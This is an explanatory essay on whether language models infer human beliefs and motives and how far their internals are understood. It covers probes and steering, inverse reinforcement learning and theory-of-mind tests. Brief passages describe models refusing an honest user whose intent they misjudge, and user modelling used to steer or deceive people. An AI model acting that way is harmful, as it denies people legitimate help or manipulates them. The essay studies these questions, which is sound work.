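# Whether AI systems model human motivation, and how far we understand the systems themselves

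## What does it mean to understand a person's motives, or a machine's workings?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. People who write about the future of this technology often claim both that advanced AI systems can, or will be able to, work out what people believe, want and intend, and that nobody, including the builders, can fully explain how these systems reach their outputs.

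Neither claim implies the other. A program could be very good at inferring people's motives even if its engineers fully understood how it worked, or it could be bad at this and still be opaque to them. Writers discuss the claims together because, if both were true, an AI system would understand the person talking to it, but that person would not understand the system. In a 2026 editorial, Horvitz and West warned that AI's understanding of people may outpace people's understanding of AI. Both claims also stem from the way developers make language models.

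### How developers make a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that add information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sporting meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

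The weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts, determine what the layers do to the vectors. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After enough repetitions, over text from much of the internet, the weights hold whatever helps to predict human writing. That includes spelling and geography, and presumably something about why people do what they do, since so much writing depends on it.

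This stage trains a network to continue text rather than to answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. They also have human raters label its outputs, then adjust the weights to make the kinds of response the raters prefer more likely. Many recent models are further trained to write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. People choose the data, the objective and the adjustment rule at every stage, but no programmer writes the rules that the network ends up using. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

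### Wanting, believing and a locked door

Someone who asks a chat assistant how to open a locked front door without a key may be a burglar or a tenant who left the keys inside.

A person's motivation is what they want or are trying to bring about, and it explains their actions only together with their beliefs. The tenant wants to be indoors, believes that the lock is in the way, and believes that the assistant might know a trick. A tenant with the same want who believed that the neighbour had a spare key would ring the neighbour's bell instead. False beliefs guide action just as true ones do. If a flatmate has come home and unlocked the door without the tenant noticing, the tenant will go on asking about locks, and an observer who predicts the tenant's behaviour from the state of the door will get it wrong.

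Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. A standard test of it, the false-belief task, has the same structure as the story of the flatmate. A character puts an object somewhere, someone moves it while the character is away, and the person taking the test has to say where the character will look for it.

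"Understanding" the person at the door can mean several things, and a system may do one without the others. The least demanding is predicting what the person does next. After a question about opening a lock, the next message is quite likely to be about tools or the price of a locksmith. A system could learn that from many similar conversations without representing a motive internally.

To represent why the person asks, the system would also need an internal state that differs between the tenant and the burglar and shapes what it expects in situations unlike the ones it learned from. For example, it would expect the tenant to wait and the burglar to leave if the landlord were on the way with a key. In a language model, the place to look for such a state is the user model, which is the information about its user that the model holds internally and that affects its replies.

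A user model can be wrong, as Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They try to extract who the model thinks the user is, so the user's real identity cannot settle whether they have extracted it correctly. A wrong user model can also affect how the model responds. When they altered the inferred intent inside small open models but kept the wording of a harmful request the same, the models' refusals changed. In the locked-door example, that would mean the tenant and the burglar can send the same sentence and get different answers, and an honest tenant whom the model has misjudged can get the burglar's answer.

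Understanding a person's motives is also different from acting on the person's behalf. An accurate picture of the tenant lets a system help, but it could also let a system steer somebody cold and tired towards the most expensive locksmith in town. Deception draws on the same ability. Keller and Eisenmann recall an argument from research on children that nobody can try to plant a false belief without grasping that others can hold one. In one of the experiments they describe, a burglar asks where an expensive item is, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, consistently suggested pointing him to a different room. Few people would object to that, but it shows that an output can fit what a person wants and still work against him. A system can also help without any picture of the person. An assistant that always replies with the number of a licensed locksmith would help the tenant and not the burglar, without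 modelling either of them.

### What there is to know about a machine

Understanding a language model also has distinct parts. One is knowledge of its architecture and training, which its builders have because they chose them. Keller and Eisenmann examine this knowledge using David Marr's proposal that a full account of any information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries out the procedure. For a language model, all three seem to be known. The developers chose the training objective, the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the chips consist of ordinary logic gates. Yet models show capabilities and behaviours that researchers fail to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture, which is known as the black-box problem. The model performs the same series of multiplications whether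 a question is about locks or soup, so describing the series doesn't explain why it gives a particular answer.

Being able to predict the model's behaviour is a different kind of knowledge, and a good deal of it can be gained without examining the model's internals. A tester could send a thousand versions of the question about the door and count how often the model helps. Barez and colleagues call such work behavioural, meaning that it treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. This work is fast, takes few resources, and is enough for many purposes.

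The weakness of behavioural tests is that models can produce identical outputs in very different ways. Imagine two models that both help every tenant in a test and refuse every burglar. One relies on signs that the writer lives at the address. The other relies on polite phrasing, which the tenants in the test happened to use more often. The two models score equally, but the second would also help a polite burglar. Predicting what a person will do without understanding their motives has the same weakness, because it works only until the circumstances change. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

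To tell the two models apart, we would need to know the computation that produces the output, that is, which internal quantities carried the words "my flat" through to the decision to help, and by what steps. Research that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. The second claim is about this kind of understanding. Builders know the architecture and the training procedure, and they can predict much of what a model does under conditions like those they have tested. But they cannot in general state the computation behind a given answer, and as long as they cannot, they also have trouble saying how far their predictions hold beyond the tests. A few partial explanations exist, but they do not refute the claim, which is only that we do not "fully" understand these systems.

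### What a probe shows

Models are hard to understand even though researchers with access to one can record every artificial neuron exactly. In brain imaging, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, the smallest unit of measurement typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researchers record activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so if a finished model treats a tenant and a burglar differently within a conversation, the difference has to pass through the activations.

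A common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier. To build one for the locked door, researchers would collect conversations labelled "tenant" or "burglar", record the activation vector h at a chosen layer for each conversation, and fit a formula such as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are numbers that the probe learns and g turns the result into a probability for each label. If the probe then labels fresh conversations correctly, the activations at that layer contain information that separates the two groups in the data.

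That finding is weaker than it sounds. Perhaps the burglars in the collection wrote shorter messages, and the probe has learned to detect short messages. Or perhaps the probe is so flexible that it would find a pattern in anything. Barez and colleagues recommend a standard check for the second problem, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. Even if the probe passes, later layers may never use the information it found. Each layer largely adds to the vectors it receives and passes them on, so information written early can remain readable in later layers even if none of them uses it. An alarm that flags likely burglars only needs the information to be present, but explaining why the model refused also requires knowing whether the model used it.

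To find out about use, researchers have to intervene. Steering means changing activations on purpose to test whether they cause a behaviour. In one common recipe the researcher averages the activations over the tenant conversations and over the burglar conversations, takes the difference v, and adds it to the activations in a new conversation:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If a refusal turns into advice while the request stays the same, v influences the reply. One can also go the other way, delete the probe's direction from h, and see whether the behaviour suffers. Neither test is clean. An unchanged reply does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the network may hold a second copy of it. A changed reply may come about through side effects on other features, which is why Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself,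 as an explanation of the mechanism.

The gap between presence and use can be very wide. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had an 80-layer open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning a research project. The characters ranged over four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and none of them stated any credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's level from how the partner wrote. A probe at layer 8 named the level correctly 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 32% for a baseline that used surface features of the text. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise, transplanted the difference in activations from one to the other at a given layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer:

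E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Each p is the probability that a last-layer probe assigns to the level in the source dialogue. E is therefore about 0 if nothing carries over to the last layer and about 1 if everything does. E was 0.01 at layer 8, where the partner's expertise was easiest to read, and 0.86 at layer 36. By layer 40 it had passed 0.90, while the probes' accuracy had dropped almost to chance.

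This measure relies on a probe at a depth where probes can hardly detect the partner's expertise any more, so a check on the output itself is important. Transplants in late layers changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while transplants at layer 8 left them almost unchanged. The experiment used only one model and a tiny set of dialogues, which the same model wrote. It shows that the gap can occur, but provides little evidence about where it lies in other models.

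In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a small preprint, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap between decodability and causality within a single layer. They used a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down into features, which are properties that activations encode, often as directions. They ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, so the order of the effects seems better supported than the size of the difference.

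Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those activations, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction. Given the middle-layer result, a probe that finds no trace of "burglar" in a model's activations does not show that the model refused for some other reason.

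## Can motives be inferred from behaviour?

Someone who watches a stranger rattle a locked front door can judge the stranger's motives only from behaviour, including speech, because there are no activations to record. Most onlookers would still form a view of what the stranger wants. Whether behaviour can settle what someone wants, even in principle, is partly a mathematical question.

### Running a planner backwards

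Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and started her next errand, or she may move erratically. They propose that an observer chooses between these explanations by running a model of planning in reverse.

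Planning forwards means starting from a goal and working out which actions reach it at little cost. Inverse planning starts from the actions and looks for a goal that would have made them a sensible plan, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with this goal would act this way. The second, the prior, is the probability that they have the goal, judged before seeing them act. Suppose that of every 100 people who stand at a locked door, 95 are tenants and 5 are burglars, and that a tenth of the tenants but half of the burglars look up at the first-floor windows. When someone looks up, the observer compares 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for a tenant with 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for a burglar, so the probability that the person is a tenant is still about 79%. With a different prior,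 someone who looks up could be more likely to be a burglar.

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They asked the volunteers to think of the dots as intelligent aliens and to rate how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When a dot went around a wall with a gap, the volunteers thought it was unlikely to be heading for the goal straight through the gap. They inferred much less from the same path when the wall was solid.

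The researchers compared these ratings with several models. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal and every detour is noise correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. Letting the dot change its goal along the way raised the correlation to 0.97. A rule of thumb that uses only the dot's latest step did nearly as well, at 0.96, because most paths were easy to interpret. It failed mainly where the earlier part of the path mattered. In a second experiment, the volunteers saw a longer path first and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.57 for the fixed-goal model, 0.91 for the rule of thumb and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

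These figures measure agreement with people's judgements, in a tiny world where the experimenters had labelled every possible goal. They also leave out false beliefs, since the models are built on the assumption that the dot knows the maze. But they suggest that people interpret simple actions through something like inverse planning. The fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best when the setting for how reliably the dot pursues its goal was low, which allowed it to explain detours as mistakes. The same path could therefore come from a purposeful dot that changed its goal or a clumsy dot that kept the same one. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed for this sort of reason, and write that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what agents' minds are like.

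### Eight cups of tea out of ten

Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer scientists' version of the same task. The observer watches an agent and infers its reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and still found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the crudest example, an agent that is indifferent to everything, for which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives, but this is a convenient convention that nothing in the data supports.

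People do not behave optimally, so much later work assumes "noisy rationality" instead:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the option they value most. Baker and colleagues used the same rule for their dots.

Now suppose that a person at an office drinks machine takes tea over coffee 8 times in 10. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so

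exp(β × (value of tea − value of coffee)) = 4

and β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. There are two unknowns and one equation, so many combinations fit equally well.

| β | Value of tea minus value of coffee | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | likes tea better and chooses rather carelessly |
| 2 | 0.69 | likes tea slightly better and chooses more carefully |
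| −1 | −1.39 | likes coffee better and systematically chooses against it |

The difference between β = 1 and β = 2 matters little, because it only changes the unit of value. Anyone who wants to please this person should bring tea in both cases, but coffee if β = −1.

More observations do not reveal β. Suppose the office starts giving away a biscuit with each coffee, and the person now takes tea and coffee equally often. If β is 1, the biscuit is worth 1.39 to the person, and if β is 2, it is worth 0.69. If β is −1, it is worth −1.39, so the contrarian dislikes biscuits. Reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves their products unchanged, so the contrarian makes exactly the same choices as the tea lover in every situation.

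Nobody seriously believes in the contrarian, but no choice of drink is evidence against him. Our reason for dismissing him must therefore be something other than the drink chosen.

### Any motive fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, with values between −1 and 1. p is the planner, the process that turns what the person wants into what the person does, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, the complete rule for what they do in every situation:

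p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to infer R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by granting the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of the whole policy. It can already predict what the person would do in any situation, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. If it still cannot work out something about the person's motives, better prediction will not help.

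Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which proves the theorem. So if nothing restricts the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any motive.

They then build three "degenerate" pairs, each of which reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly:

- (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the usual behaviour regardless. Our tea drinker doesn't care about drinks and takes tea out of pure habit.
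- (p_g, R_π). The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner takes the largest reward on offer. The tea drinker wants to do precisely what they do, down to the two cups of coffee, and never makes a mistake.
- (−p_g, −R_π). Both signs are reversed. The tea drinker hates every choice they make, and the planner always picks the most hated option.

An assistant that acted on any of these would be useless or worse. To measure how much worse, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the gap between the value of the best course of action and the value of the one taken:

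Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Here π is the assistant's own policy and R is what the person really wants. The paper uses a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues: whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose the assistant must serve our tea drinker either tea or coffee. If it brings tea and the person rates tea at −1 and coffee at 1, the regret is 2, the maximum possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. An assistant that has never met the person can also toss a coin, so perfect knowledge of the person's habits gives the assistant no better guarantee if it assumes nothing about planners.

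### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. That preference is usually enough to overcome impossibility results of this kind, but, surprisingly, the paper argues that it isn't enough here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Any program that outputs a fitting pair (p, R) can be made to output the policy by adding a short instruction to apply p to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A degenerate pair can be described by the policy plus a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

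Another reason the contrarian is hard to rule out is that, whatever the right pair (p, R) is, the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour equally well and needs only a couple of extra minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity don't make the idea work either. If we count running time as well as length, the habit explanation does as well as before, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but we could still meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair for half of all situations and another for the rest, then adjusting the proportions.

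However, simplicity leads the observer astray only if the right pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs, which are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that the right pair has to specify all of a person's biases in detail. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include how much of each bid was due to bias, which someone who knows only the bids does not know.

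But a complicated pair could still give the shortest description of the policy. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if what produces it in people's heads consists of wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might run through the right pair. Every degenerate pair has the policy as an ingredient, so it would have to contain that program plus a wrapper, making it a few bits longer than the right pair. The conjecture also resembles an argument that would make simplicity useless in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one can always write down a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

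I think this objection weakens the claim about the habit explanation more than the claim about the contrarian. Even if the right pair is the shortest, its mirror image is only a few minus signs longer, and how much those count depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable for this purpose. The comparison with physics is also limited, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can accept an odd split between laws and starting conditions, whereas an assistant that tries to give people what they want depends on getting the split right. It's also possible that nothing in people's heads corresponds neatly to a reward function, in which case there would be no single right pair to find.

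### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot get these from observation alone. For the tea drinker, one such assumption, that β is positive, rules out the contrarian and leaves a person who likes tea better.

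Asking people whether they like tea only produces more behaviour, because speech is behaviour too and the policy already covers it. The contrarian who likes coffee but chooses tea may also say "tea" when asked. Speech becomes evidence about motives once the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say, at least when they gain nothing by lying. This assumption seems safe for drinks, but it is less safe for people's accounts of their own reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

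People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Developmental psychology gives some idea of what these are. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe a long-standing proposal that people expect agents to seek rewards and avoid costs, given what the agents believe, and report that children interpret others this way by the age of five. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expected even moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal. An observer who expects efficiency would reject the explanation that an agent is seeking the worst option.

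However, human agreement about motives is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So we can use shared judgement to conclude that the tea drinker likes tea, but it may not be enough to determine whether someone who keeps putting money into a losing business is stubborn or committed.

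A more principled source would be a theory of why people make mistakes. On the "resource-rational" view, thinking takes time and effort, and many apparent errors come from using limited thinking well. Someone who grabs the nearest cup avoids having to make a decision. The contrarian makes no sense on this view, since he would have to work out which drink he prefers and then ignore the result. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that such a theory could in principle provide priors over planners and explain many biases as sensible in some past environment. They object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. The objection seems right if the theory is meant to derive the assumptions from nothing. A rough version may still be useful for narrowing down which errors to expect, but it is then one more assumption that observers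 bring with them.

### What follows once the planner is known

The mathematics is much easier if the observer can assume that the person plans ahead. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers a noisily rational person who cares about the future, and supposes that the observer knows exactly how noisy the person's choices are and how much the person discounts later rewards. The observer still cannot fully determine the rewards. With n situations and k possible actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The person's choice frequencies supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the frequencies in each situation add up to 1, so n unknowns are left over.

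At the drinks machine n is 1 and k is 2. The observer learns the difference between tea and coffee but not their absolute level, and nobody needs to know the level. With many situations the leftover unknowns do matter. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any function v, a number for how good each situation is to be in, and still find a reward function that yields the observed behaviour:

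f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, λ is the noise level, which corresponds to 1/β, and γ is the discount on the future. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum is over all s′. The formula lets an observer shift value freely between an action and its consequences. For example, our tea drinker may love the taste of tea, or they may find it dull but avoid coffee because they want to sleep at night.

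In this case, more observation does help. Cao and colleagues show that if an observer sees the same person under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, the observer can determine the reward function up to a constant. For example, an observer could tell someone who loves tea from someone who wants to sleep by watching them use a machine that offers decaffeinated coffee.

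This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer here starts with the right planner. If the planner is wrong, seeing more environments may only make the observer confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a person sets the alarm for six every night and turns it off every morning. An observer who assumes only occasional slips will, after a hundred mornings, conclude that the person wants to stay in bed. An observer whose planner allows for weakness in the moment can conclude that the person wants to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, which found that repeated mistakes can mislead an inference that treats mistakes as random noise. Evans and colleagues responded by inferring particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the person's preferences.

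*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a person can depart from each of the standard models of behaviour without making the inferred rewards faulty. It also fully describes the ambiguity that remains when the model is correct. It does not identify the right model for people, and it starts from the premise that the link between preferences and behaviour is "practically impossible to fully capture with a simple model".

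Observers who are wrong about a person's beliefs will also misread what the person wants, as can happen with the tenant who doesn't know that a flatmate has unlocked the door. The same problem arises when observers try to infer an AI system's aims from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's beliefs about the world and the facts strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. The study therefore evaluates an agent's actions against both its beliefs and the facts.

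Looking inside an agent could also settle cases that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that she will probably lose. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variable names mean what they seem to mean. With a human Alice, we would first need to know what her brain states represent.

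### Language models as a source of assumptions

In the maze experiments, researchers had to specify by hand which goals were possible and how a dot with each goal would move. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want and how they try to get it, so it could supply both. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests this idea.

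In that paper's method, the language model first proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers. For each hypothesis, a separate call to the model estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates with what the agent did.

In the test scenes, an agent chooses between restaurants. The scenes vary in which restaurants are open and which one the agent walks towards. Someone who passes an open restaurant on the way to another tells us more about their motives than someone who passes a closed one. In a first study, the method produced suitable hypotheses and drew sensible conclusions from the agent's actions. A second study compared several versions of the method with an exact Bayesian calculation. That calculation also assumes that the agent plans, so agreement with it would show that a language model applies the usual assumptions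 consistently, but not whether they are true of people.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared language models with a large dataset of human decisions. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, overestimated how rationally people choose, both when simulating choices and when predicting them. Their predictions were closer to how people expect one another to choose than to how people actually choose.

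This shared expectation of rough rationality helps with the problem of the contrarian, because an observer needs it to dismiss him. But the models also seem to have picked up the human mistake of expecting too much rationality. An observer who makes this mistake tends to take errors for wishes, and would be inclined to conclude that the person who turns off the alarm wants to stay in bed.

Liu and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may make different predictions about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments from psychology and economics on several families of language models. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like humans, while in tasks about beliefs the advanced large models often answered rationally. Those were the models' own choices, however, and a model that chooses rationally could still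 predict that people will make mistakes.

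## How well do language models infer beliefs and motives in tests?

Most tests of whether a language model can work out what someone believes or wants come from psychology tests designed for people. The best known is the false-belief task, and debate over what models' scores on it mean has shaped much of the later work.

### The key in the box

In a typical test item, a tenant puts the cellar key in a wooden box in the hall and goes to work. While the tenant is out, the flatmate moves the key to a lidded basket and leaves. The tenant comes home and wants the key, and the model must predict where the tenant will look first.

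In one test story, a tenant leaves a key in a box, and a flatmate moves it to a basket while the tenant is out. The system must say where the tenant will look for the key. The correct answer is the box, because the tenant doesn't know about the move. A system that tracks only where the key is would say the basket. A good test adds a control story in which the tenant watches the flatmate move the key, so the correct answer is the basket. Without that control, a system that always names the first container would get full marks.

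If both containers are instead made of clear plastic, the tenant can see from the doorway where the key is, so the answer becomes the basket. Nearly all the words are the same, so a system that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer "the box".

Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) summarise the early dispute in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* Michal Kosinski gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, each with true-belief controls and reversed versions. The older models solved none, two models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier studies. Kosinski thought the ability might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, though he allowed for other explanations.

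Tomer Ullman found that the accuracy of GPT-3-class models fell sharply when he made small changes to the test, such as making a container transparent, asking about a different character's belief or slightly changing the wording. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar drops and compared the models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading cues from the people around him. Ullman tested weaker models than GPT-4, so his results do not contradict Kosinski's, but they show that a model can solve the standard item without keeping track of anybody's belief.

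A wrong answer to an altered item is also ambiguous. Another group found that some of these failures went away when the prompt spelled out an intermediate step. In the item with the plastic containers, a model might track the tenant's beliefs but lack the common sense about plastic needed to conclude that the tenant can see the key from the door.

James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on many of them, but was relatively weak at detecting a faux pas, which requires noticing that a speaker has unintentionally said something inappropriate. Llama-2-70B did worse than GPT-4 on most tests but seemed to do better on this one. Follow-up analyses suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know the remark was inappropriate, which is the right answer when somebody has committed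 a faux pas.

Other tests concern beliefs about beliefs. If the flatmate thinks that the tenant thinks the key is in the box, the flatmate has a second-order belief, and higher orders add more layers. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT models reached only the most basic order of such reasoning, while people reached at least the second.

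### More models and harder stories

Babarczy and colleagues used an adapted version of the Strange Stories, a test from 1994 in which the reader explains why a character said or did something. The character may be joking, lying or hinting, so the words alone rarely explain the behavior. They compared five models with people and varied how many useful clues and how much distracting material each story contained. The performance of the earlier and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues. GPT-4o did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions.

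Memory of the original stories may contribute to scores like this, because psychologists have used them for three decades. But an earlier study, by Max van Duijn and colleagues, also tested models on a version with changed names and places and on entirely new stories. Compared with the original stories, scores on these were about the same for models trained to follow instructions and slightly lower for models without that training.

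Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose weights are public. They used 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. Every passage stops just before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible endings:

log odds = log P(first location) − log P(second location)

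If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where chance would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. Most of the models were small and from older generations, and they had to continue a sentence without reasoning first, so their scores are a poor guide to what a large chat assistant can do. About one adult in six got the answer wrong, so a single mistake can hardly prove that anyone lacks a theory of mind.

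Trott and colleagues also asked how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. People's answers depended on whether the character had seen the object being moved, and no model's probabilities could fully account for this effect. But both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and the effect in people was well within the models' range. People's answers in these tests may therefore also come partly from habits of language.

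All these tests score a final answer or its probability. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead had models list what every character in a story believes. The paper illustrates why with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also state that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should assume Alice still thinks the ball is in the box.

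One benchmark has 895 stories with 22,343 beliefs. When models had to extract the beliefs from a story, the best F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented beliefs, was 61.6%. When models were given the beliefs and only had to label them, for example as true or false, private or shared, the best accuracy was 86%. Models had the most difficulty deciding which characters had access to which facts. However, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answer key. The researchers chose it after comparing candidate models with human annotations of 21 stories. A model can lose marks for disagreeing with Claude, so some of the 38-point gap between the best F1 score and a perfect one may reflect different but defensible ways of listing a character's beliefs.

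### Playing against an opponent

A story's writer has already picked out the facts that matter. In a repeated game, a player has to infer the opponent's expectations from their moves, while the opponent may be doing the same.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games, with 251 people and 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of a few models from four families. The large number of runs makes the averages more precise but does not mean that many different models were tested. In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that accounted for how its own moves would change the employee's expectations.

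Some of the models also played with a prompt that made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. It raised the average payoff of each of them:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

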